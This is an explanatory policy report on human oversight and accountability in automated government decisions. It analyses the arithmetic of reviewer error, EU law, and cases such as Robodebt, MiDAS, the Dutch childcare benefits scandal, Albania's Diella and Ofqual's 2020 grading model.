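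Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Each application has only two possible outcomes, so overturning a wrong decision always corrects it. Review then lowers the number of errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*

When 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, reviewers have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. In the example they are less than seven times as likely. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time.

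| Change to the example | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 685 |
| Reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors | 500 | 485 |
| Reviewers wrongly overturn only 1 per cent | 500 | 495 |
| The system errs in 15 per cent of cases | 1,500 | 1,455 |
| The system errs in 1 per cent of cases | 100 | 377 |
| Reviewers see only 1,000 doubtful cases, 300 of them wrong | 500 | 461 |

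Better software makes the requirement harder to meet. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the same reviewers nearly quadruple the number of errors, because almost every decision they could overturn is correct. Sending them only the doubtful cases works better, if the organisation can identify them. Review may also be worthwhile when some errors are much worse than others. In the original example, the reviewers prevent 100 errors and cause 285, so they do more good than harm only if the errors they prevent are on average more than 2.85 times as serious as those they cause.

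Real reviewers often fall short of this standard. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of more than a hundred studies, which found that, on average across many tasks, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In some settings, the combination does better.

Child protection appears to be one area where human reviewers keep control of the decision. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases in a county in the United States. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would later be removed from home. The workers looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of those decisions and were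 free to ignore it. Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

The workers considered more than the score when deciding which families to investigate. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus on what had changed and what the caller had reported. The benefits came mostly in the more complicated cases.

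The trial compared workers who had the algorithm's score with workers who did not. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills used statistics to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the score helped workers, which the trial tested directly.

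The result is probably partly due to the workers having information that the algorithm lacked, including the details of the latest allegation, knowing what the score was based on, and discussing each case as a group. A lone reviewer who sees only the software's recommendation and the data behind it has none of these advantages.

Reviewers may also do better with guidance on where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how far to trust each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9. The colour of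 the light came from the average rating of three other language models, so the physicians caught more errors partly by relying on more AI.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. All three require safeguards, which under the contract and consent exceptions include the right to ask for a human to intervene, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision.

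This rule still applies to a decision that a human has only nominally approved. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out another way around the rule, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to someone with a low score.

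The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, each company could have avoided responsibility, because SCHUFA made no lending decisions and the bank had not calculated the score. The ruling comes close to a test of effective control, since it depends on how much the score matters in practice and not just on who signs. The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly", so it is unclear how often a bank has to depart from the scores to fall outside the rule.

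Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, given that the physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI critically. The article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

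These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

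The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, asks organisations in its guidance to give reviewers enough time, training and support (EDPS, 2025). It also asks them not to use reviewers as a fallback to take responsibility when a system fails.

### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion. The remaining seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", which generally meant that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the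 software.

Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not affect the many systems in which a person already makes the final decision. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. American judges, for instance, frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Requiring meaningful involvement does not solve the problem either. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more, even when it was wrong.

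Some of the guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that nobody is really deciding. But the reviewers in the worked example overturned 385 of 10,000 decisions, nearly four times the rate of the Polish clerks, and 285 of those changes were mistakes. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want people to override it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

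His second objection is that oversight policies make poor systems easier to adopt and protect those who chose them. An agency can praise its software as more objective than its staff and, when critics point out errors, reply that staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's precision while also calling it a "second opinion". The agency's leaders and the software's vendor are then less likely to have to justify their choices, and the official who approved the result can take the blame.

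Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with "institutional oversight". In the first stage, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. If it wants people and software to decide together, it would have to show by experiment that the combination works, ideally first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it, and plan how to monitor the combination afterwards.

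In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. The proposal moves the main human decision from individual cases to the choice of system, where people have more time and can see the overall error rate.

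The child protection trial fits this approach fairly well. Deciding which families to investigate takes a lot of individual judgement, so Green would leave it to people unless rigorous research showed that an algorithm helped them. Grimon and Mills provide such research, and their results suggest that his pessimism about reviewers does not apply everywhere. Green accepts that better training and design could improve oversight, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's advice, but he doubts that these changes would remove the problem.

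Institutional oversight has weaknesses of its own. An agency that wants to buy a system may design a test that the system is likely to pass, and council members may not know enough to challenge the results. Oversight is also easiest to test when the software gives one recommendation per case, as in the trials with doctors and social workers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual models of oversight assume this kind of system. Before testing oversight of an AI agent, an agency would have to decide which of the agent's many steps a person should check.

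## What happened where public bodies let software decide?

Official inquiries, auditors and courts have examined several governments that used software to decide, or help decide, who owed the state money. The best-documented cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. All three used fairly simple technology, and none used an AI agent or a language model. Robodebt spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, MiDAS compared records and applied fixed rules, and the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to choose which applications to check.

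### Robodebt

Australians on welfare report their earnings every fortnight because each fortnight's benefit depends on what they earned. The tax office held yearly figures. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services used software to spread those figures evenly across the year, a method called income averaging, and compare the result with what each person had reported. If the average was higher, the department treated the difference as undeclared income and asked for money back. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA.

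Suppose a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her income for the year is $19,500, or $750 a fortnight on average, so the software counts $750 as unreported income for each fortnight she was on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, she receives a bill for $4,225 that she does not owe.

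Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount all year. An academic who studied the method for the royal commission into Robodebt wrote in The Conversation that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. They are particularly unlikely for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, and those who did not reply could receive a debt based on the average. Mortgage Business reported that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023), or just under $2,000 each. The commission also heard from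 mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept it for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that several oversight agencies looked into the scheme during that time and that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging. Each tribunal decision settled only one person's case, so the department could keep averaging everyone else's income. Officials also ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal.

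Litigation ended Australia's Robodebt scheme. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful. The following year the government settled a class action for $1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, not compensation. It also reduced to zero every debt based on averaged income. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2024 the head of Australia's public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct.

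### MiDAS

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System in October 2013, while still recovering from the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3 per cent, and in 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

MiDAS decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and which recipients had committed fraud. It compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. When the two differed, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire and could record a finding of fraud if the claimant did not answer in time. Many people had stopped checking their accounts because they no longer received benefits. Fraud also requires intent, and a mismatch does not show whether anyone meant to deceive, since the employer may have made the mistake.

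The agency could demand repayment, add a penalty of four times the amount and take the money from wages and tax refunds. Bridge Michigan reported that the state had designed the system to work without human oversight, so nobody had to approve the finding first. It also reported that the system wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims.

Michigan Public (2016) reported that when the state reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated fraud findings, 93 per cent were wrong. That figure is the share of the reviewed accusations that MiDAS got wrong, not the share of all claimants. Because most claimants are honest, a system can judge most of them correctly and still produce mainly false accusations. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and a system flags all 100 but also a tenth of the honest claimants. It makes 1,090 accusations, of which 990, or 91 per cent, are false. An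 official who telephoned those 1,090 people before fining them could have cleared many.

Involving staff did not solve the problem either. In 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 other fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, many of which its employees had handled in part. It had reversed about 47.5 per cent of those it reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That was about half the rate for fully automated findings, but some of the difference may be due to the kinds of cases staff saw.

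In autumn 2015, two years after MiDAS launched, the agency announced that employees would start double-checking its findings. A state audit the following spring found that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better, FOX 17 (2016) reported. Michigan agreed to wider reforms in 2017 and to a $20 million settlement in 2022. It later awarded Deloitte, a consulting firm, a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

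### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and settles the exact amount later. According to a parliamentary report summarised in NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), from 2012 the authority regarded parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the cost. Parents lost the allowance without being told why, and often had to repay everything they had received, even over a small mistake.

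From 2013 the authority used a model to help choose which applications to check. The model scored each application for the risk of error, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined high-scoring applications themselves, but the model's output did not include the reasons for a high score. The Dutch data protection regulator later ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. People therefore still made the decisions about fraud and repayment, but the model influenced which parents faced them.

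The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). One mother had to repay €1,500 a month, which was more than she earned. Penalties raised her debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took her two daughters into care. DutchNews counted over 1,600 children removed by social workers from affected families, while DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports 3,104 court-ordered removals. Neither figure shows how many of the children would have stayed at home without these debts.

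In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents. The strict demands for repayment ended only after October 2019, when the highest administrative court abandoned its earlier reading of the law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister returned to office after the election. Prosecutors decided not to bring a criminal case against the authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another.

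A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and law"), examined how this happened and blamed all three branches of government. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the inquiry found that the cabinet and parliament had failed residents, agencies such as the tax authority had acted unlawfully, and the courts had offered no protection.

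Compensating parents for the harm has caused new errors. Officials assumed at the start that the tax authority's records of its letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had never received one. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that about 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. According to NL Times (2026), the ministry did not explicitly deny this but said it could not give a well-founded number without reassessing every file.

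### Software, law and management

Some of the harm came from the rules or from the people in charge, and would have happened even if clerks had done by hand what the software did.

| Case | What automation added | What law, policy and management added |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Debts went out in large numbers without a person investigating each one | Officials chose an unlawful method and kept it despite warnings |
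| MiDAS | Software turned mismatched records into findings of fraud | State law allowed heavy penalties, and the agency relied on online notices that many people missed |
| Dutch benefits | A model directed checks at certain families, partly by nationality | Officials and judges required full repayment for small errors |

The Dutch case depended least on software. The first parents were affected in 2004, about nine years before the authority introduced the risk model. If it had chosen at random which families to check, it would have discriminated less, but parents with a missing form would still have had to repay the whole allowance.

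Robodebt's central mistake was a calculation that any clerk could have done on paper. But clerks would have needed years to do it for 400,000 people, and some would probably have noticed that the students whose cases they handled had not worked all year. Automation removed both obstacles and shifted the work of finding and correcting errors from the department to each recipient.

MiDAS is the clearest failure of automation, since the finding of fraud itself was automatic. But managers still decided what would happen when someone did not answer. They could have had the system send unanswered cases to an employee, though this would have taken more staff time.

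Better technology would have fixed little of this. A modern AI system might estimate a student's fortnightly earnings more accurately than simple averaging does, but the result would still be an estimate of something her payslips could show. It could also have applied the Dutch repayment rule without mistakes, but the rule would still have been harsh.

Strict controls serve a purpose, because a government that stops checking claims loses money to fraud. The choice is therefore not simply between software and leniency. During the pandemic, Michigan's agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS, according to an audit described by Bridge Michigan.

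### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania gave an AI system a title before it had decisions to make. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The state information agency, AKSHI, developed and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported his announcement that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would supervise it.

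Diella does not appear to have awarded any contracts in its first year. In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the public procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications had only just been drafted, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own.

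Diella's routine work on the e-Albania portal is more substantial. In November 2026 the avatar claimed more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents there, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. But helping someone obtain a certificate is much easier than judging competing bids for a road. The totals also measure only how much people use the service, not how often it gives a wrong answer.

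Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that mention Diella, the "virtual minister". The decrees made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. It decided that it could not review the decrees in this kind of case because they concerned one person, the prime minister, and did not create general rules or new state bodies.

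In its reasons, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and said the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. Using AI cannot create public powers or transfer them from the officials who hold them by law, and those officials remain responsible for how they use it, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains. The court also required a clear legal basis for such systems, human oversight and a way to suspend them if someone may have tampered with the data. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

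The ruling settles who has formal authority, but not who will have control in practice. An official with a risk score for each bid and no time to read the bids could end up like the Polish job-centre clerks. The court had no decision by Diella to examine, so it could not test whether this would happen.

The people who write and maintain the software also have influence over it. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that anti-corruption prosecutors took measures against eight people in December 2025, including AKSHI's director general and her deputy. The prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. By September 2026 no court had convicted anyone, and there was no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself. But AKSHI built Diella, and a corrupt developer could in principle design an automated tender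 system to favour certain companies. Bribing an automated system would be harder than bribing an official, but its developers would have more opportunity to cheat.

Rama has since become more cautious, and now plans a much smaller role for AI than the one he announced in 2025. On 17 November 2026 he presented a new centralised purchasing system and announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks, prepare documents and keep a file on each business, so that companies no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. The government's Media and Information Agency says in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that people will continue to make the decisions. Rama also promised that losing bidders would be able to check the whole process by hand, according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni"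 is created*. These checks could catch errors that a busy official misses, but how well they work will depend on whether bidders can see the risk scores and the reasons for them.

### Contracts flagged by a language model

A language model came closer to real decisions in the United States in 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, wanted to cancel contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. One of the team's engineers wrote a program that gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and prompted it to judge whether the department could do without that contract. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

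The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and published an analysis in June 2025. The model had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It also had too little information about the hospitals' operations to judge which services they could provide themselves. The department replied that its staff reviewed every contract before cancelling it. ProPublica found that at least two dozen contracts on the list had been cancelled, but this alone does not show whether the reviewers relied on the model or reached the same view independently.

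Unlike the people who received Robodebt letters, these reviewers could compare the software's answer with the full contract and ask colleagues what the work involved. Reviewers who worked only from the list could not easily have spotted a wrong value.

### Exam grades withdrawn in four days

Governments can also correct a bad automated decision quickly. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic. Teachers in England estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. To prevent generous marking, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's results in earlier years. In larger classes the model used the teacher's ranking but not the estimated grades, so a strong pupil could get a lower grade because earlier pupils at the school had done badly.

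Ofqual's model lowered almost 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Pupils received their results on 13 August, and protests followed. On 17 August the government dropped the model's results and gave pupils their teacher's grade unless the model's was higher. Some pupils had already lost university places.

The grading model's errors were much easier to see than those of the benefits software, though the model was not obviously better. Every pupil received a result on the same day and could compare it with the grade a teacher had thought fair, and pupils at the same school could see that they shared a problem. A person who got a letter about a welfare debt was usually alone in receiving it and might well have assumed the mistake was her own. The government could also switch to the teachers' grades overnight, whereas ending Robodebt meant giving up expected savings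 and repaying hundreds of millions of dollars.

The correction had a drawback, as it did in the Netherlands. Fixing the model's unfair grades meant accepting many that were too high, because teachers had been more generous than examiners. The share of top A-level grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third.

### Cases nobody investigates

The published cases are mostly disasters, because governments rarely set up a royal commission to study a benefits system that works, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often automated decisions go wrong. The child protection trial in the United States is a useful exception, since researchers planned it before they knew whether the risk score would help.

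Inquiries also seldom measure how many mistakes staff made before the software arrived. Michigan's 93 per cent error rate is terrible by any standard, but if the rate were less extreme, it would be hard to tell whether automation had made matters worse. Dutch officials and judges caused great harm through their own decisions.

Some failures also stay hidden. A person who receives a false debt of $200 may pay it because challenging it would take too long, and the payment then looks like proof that the debt was real. To find such errors, an agency would have to recheck a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody has complained about. Michigan learned its error rate by reviewing old cases, but only after thousands of people had paid.

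## Who is accountable to citizens when software has decided?

Establishing who was responsible for Robodebt took a royal commission. A person who receives a wrong government decision should ordinarily be able to find someone to answer for it without a national inquiry. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a forum, such as a court, parliament or auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

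Publishing the code of a benefits system would not meet this definition, because nobody in particular would have to examine it. A minister who orders a change to the software exercises control, but the order does not make anyone justify what they have already done. Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. The consequence can be informal. An ombudsman often has no power to punish an agency, but a critical report can lead parliament to put pressure on the minister.

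### A refusal that an official signs

Suppose software recommends refusing a woman's claim for housing benefit, an official signs the refusal letter after a quick look, and the woman appeals to a tribunal. The tribunal can still call on the official and the agency, because both have a legal duty to respond.

The explanation is the first part to fail. The official can truthfully say that she read the recommendation and signed it, which explains her own conduct but not the refusal. If the software applied a written rule, the agency can look up the rule and the figures. If it used a model that learned from past cases, even the developers may not know why it refused this claim. Questioning her then achieves little, because she soon runs out of answers and the company that built the model may treat its workings as a trade secret.

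Judgement is less of a problem, because the tribunal can set the software's result aside, look at the woman's rent and income, and decide the claim itself. That corrects only one case, though, and to judge the system a forum has to see many cases, as an auditor can.

Someone can still be punished for a decision, but it may be the wrong person. Reprimanding an official who had one minute to review each case will not change what the software recommends in later cases.

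Even before software, it was hard to find the person responsible for a decision. Policies pass through many committees and desks, and Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The fairest approach is for a forum to hold each person to account for their own contribution, but this requires knowing who did what. Software makes that harder to work out because it adds the people who supplied the data, built the model and chose the cut-off score. Punishing any member for the whole organisation's conduct would be quick, but it would be unjust to, say, a statistician who only processed the figures.

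The forum can also hold the organisation itself or the person at the top accountable, without tracing each contribution. Both approaches have limits in government. Bovens notes that most European countries do not allow criminal prosecution of the state, and a fine on a public body comes out of public money.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that with certain machines there may be no right person to find. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

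1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. Some machines learn from experience, so their makers and operators cannot predict what they will do in a particular situation.
3. Therefore nobody has enough control over some of the things these machines do.
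4. Society will go on using them, because simpler machines that people can fully check cannot do the same work.
5. Therefore some harm will occur for which it would be unjust to hold any person responsible.

The argument also assumes that the machine cannot take the blame itself.

Responsibility for an ordinary object is easier to assign. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, and if it explodes, the manufacturer is. We can divide responsibility this way because everybody knows what a candle is supposed to do. Matthias contrasts the candle with a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise average waiting times, but could not have predicted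 this wait. The system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal operation.

The argument does not excuse the officials behind Robodebt or MiDAS. Those systems followed fixed rules that people had chosen and could check, so the officials had the control that the first premise requires. The argument applies better to neural networks, including those that stop learning once an agency installs them, because people can find out what a network has learned only by testing it.

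The strongest reply is that a government can assign responsibility in advance to whoever deploys the system. Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Nobody can predict whom it will wrong tomorrow, but the agency knows there will be about 100 people and chose to use the software anyway. Matthias answers that a statistic about how well a machine usually works does not settle who is responsible for a particular error. But in footnotes he concedes two points that the reply makes into a general rule: a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky product without proper warnings, and a society may knowingly accept a risky technology for its benefits.

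Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*, by Josh Kroll, supports this reply. Kroll calls "the computer decided" a fallacy, because people choose what to automate and which rules to accept. He observes that technology executives who call their ranking systems too complex to explain can describe them in detail when asked how the next version will affect revenue. Software can also keep a complete record of the data, the rule and the result in every case, whereas nobody can record what a human official was thinking. For a complicated model, though, that record may still not give the woman refused housing benefit a reason she could dispute.

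Assigning responsibility in advance gives the forum an actor to question. Ministers have long answered for letters they never read. A committee can ask a minister why her department bought the software, how the department tested it, what error rate was accepted and why the software was not withdrawn sooner. She or her staff controlled those choices, so holding them responsible satisfies even Matthias's first premise. Green's institutional oversight would require some of these answers before the department used the software. Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar position when it held that officials remain responsible for how they use Diella.

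The reply works less well for blame. Suppose the department tested the software carefully and monitored it, and it still made an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. The minister may have to apologise and put the error right, but she has done nothing wrong, so she isn't to blame even if a rule makes her answerable. Having nobody to blame may be tolerable. In another of Matthias's examples, a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole through nobody's fault, and society bears the loss. The absence of blame is harder to accept when the state has taken someone's income, although a separate rule can still decide who pays.

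The reply also depends on choosing a person with real power over the system. If the law makes the official who signs the letters responsible, but she can neither test the software nor refuse to use it, she is responsible for decisions she can't control.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people can wrongly hold a human responsible for an automated system's behaviour when that person had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. According to the Observer, her cases include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447. The airliner's autopilot had not failed in any way covered by its certification, so only the pilots were left to blame.

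Another case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Its software failed to recognise her as she crossed the road with a bicycle. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking away from the road, but she also faced the control problem, since she was supervising a system that usually worked. An operator in a moral crumple zone may have made a real mistake and still receive far more than their share of the blame.

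*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful medicine. The hospital has made a nurse the "human in the loop", so she takes the blame for not catching the error. An official who signs automated refusals is in much the same position.

Experiments suggest that people sometimes shift blame towards the human and sometimes towards the AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a human and an AI system share responsibility, people assign more of it to the human. This is surprising, since many people distrust AI and the human has a motive to deflect blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an earlier experiment in which participants given descriptions of AI failures attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it.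 An agency could benefit from either tendency, because both draw attention to the clerk or the software and away from the managers who introduced the software.

Blaming operators more fairly would require giving them real choices. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone in ten critical situations, and an AI system limited some of them to four, two or one of the six possible responses. A person with only one permitted response lacks the causal influence that moral responsibility requires. The study recommends that where oversight is meant to prevent unethical outcomes, designers make sure overseers have this influence and the knowledge that responsibility also requires.

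### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The problems described so far arise when a decision goes wrong. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that relying on algorithms can make government less legitimate even when the decisions are good. Legitimacy is what gives a public decision procedure the right to exercise authority over people. Danaher thinks it depends on both how decisions are made and how they turn out. Cruelty to a witness would be wrong even if it produced accurate evidence, and a respectful procedure would not be legitimate if it clearly led to terrible decisions.

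Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, because legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and this reliance limits how far people can do either. He models this argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Estlund argues that better results are not enough to justify giving power to the best-informed people, because a government must also justify its decisions with reasons that the people subject to them can understand. Danaher thinks the same objection applies when a government defers to software because it performs better.

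In Amazon's warehouses, an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products lie side by side. This saves time and reduces waste, but workers can no longer find anything without the algorithm's directions. They know the purpose of the arrangement but can't follow how it works. Danaher fears that as governments adopt one useful system after another, citizens could end up in the same position with public decisions.

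Danaher argues that people whom the state can coerce must be able to examine the factors behind a decision, though not every technical detail. He rejects the possible objection that a general idea of the software's purpose is enough, for example that the tax office uses it to look for likely tax evaders. He accepts that understandable software is possible in principle but sees three obstacles. Companies and agencies keep their systems secret, machine-learning models are hard to interpret, and each new program runs on top of many others.

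Danaher considers refusing to use such systems, which he calls resistance, but rejects the idea. Refusing would be difficult because the technology is everywhere and people hardly notice it. It could also be wrong, because software can help an understaffed tax office find the money that pays for public services. Software might also reduce the influence of officials' prejudices, although he warns that programmers can build in their own.

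The alternative is accommodation, meaning that governments keep the software but find ways for people to stay involved. Danaher examines four:

- **Human review.** A reviewer cannot assess a model she does not understand. If only experts understand it, power passes to the experts, which is epistocracy again.
- **Enhancement.** Drugs or implants might improve people's reasoning, but modest improvements would not let anyone follow a model built on billions of pieces of data.
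- **Watching the authorities.** Citizens could record officials with their own cameras and devices. This would give them evidence without explaining how the software reached its result.
- **Partnership with algorithms.** Each citizen could have an AI assistant to interpret official systems. But citizens lack the government's data, would depend on whoever built the assistant, and might simply defer to it.

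Partnership has become much more practical since Danaher wrote, because anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain an official letter, but his objections still apply. The chatbot has no access to the agency's model, so it can give a plausible but wrong reason for the decision. Danaher also considers merging human minds with computers, which he regards as highly speculative. He concludes that the best hope is legally required review combined with some form of enhancement, but he is not confident that this will arrive in time.

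### A defence based on results

Danaher's first premise is demanding, since few people understand the tax code either. Chomanski (2022) proposes a weaker version in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*. If people cannot understand a decision or take part in an informed way, that is a reason to think it less legitimate, but other reasons can outweigh it. On this view, legitimacy comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use opaque software has to justify doing so.

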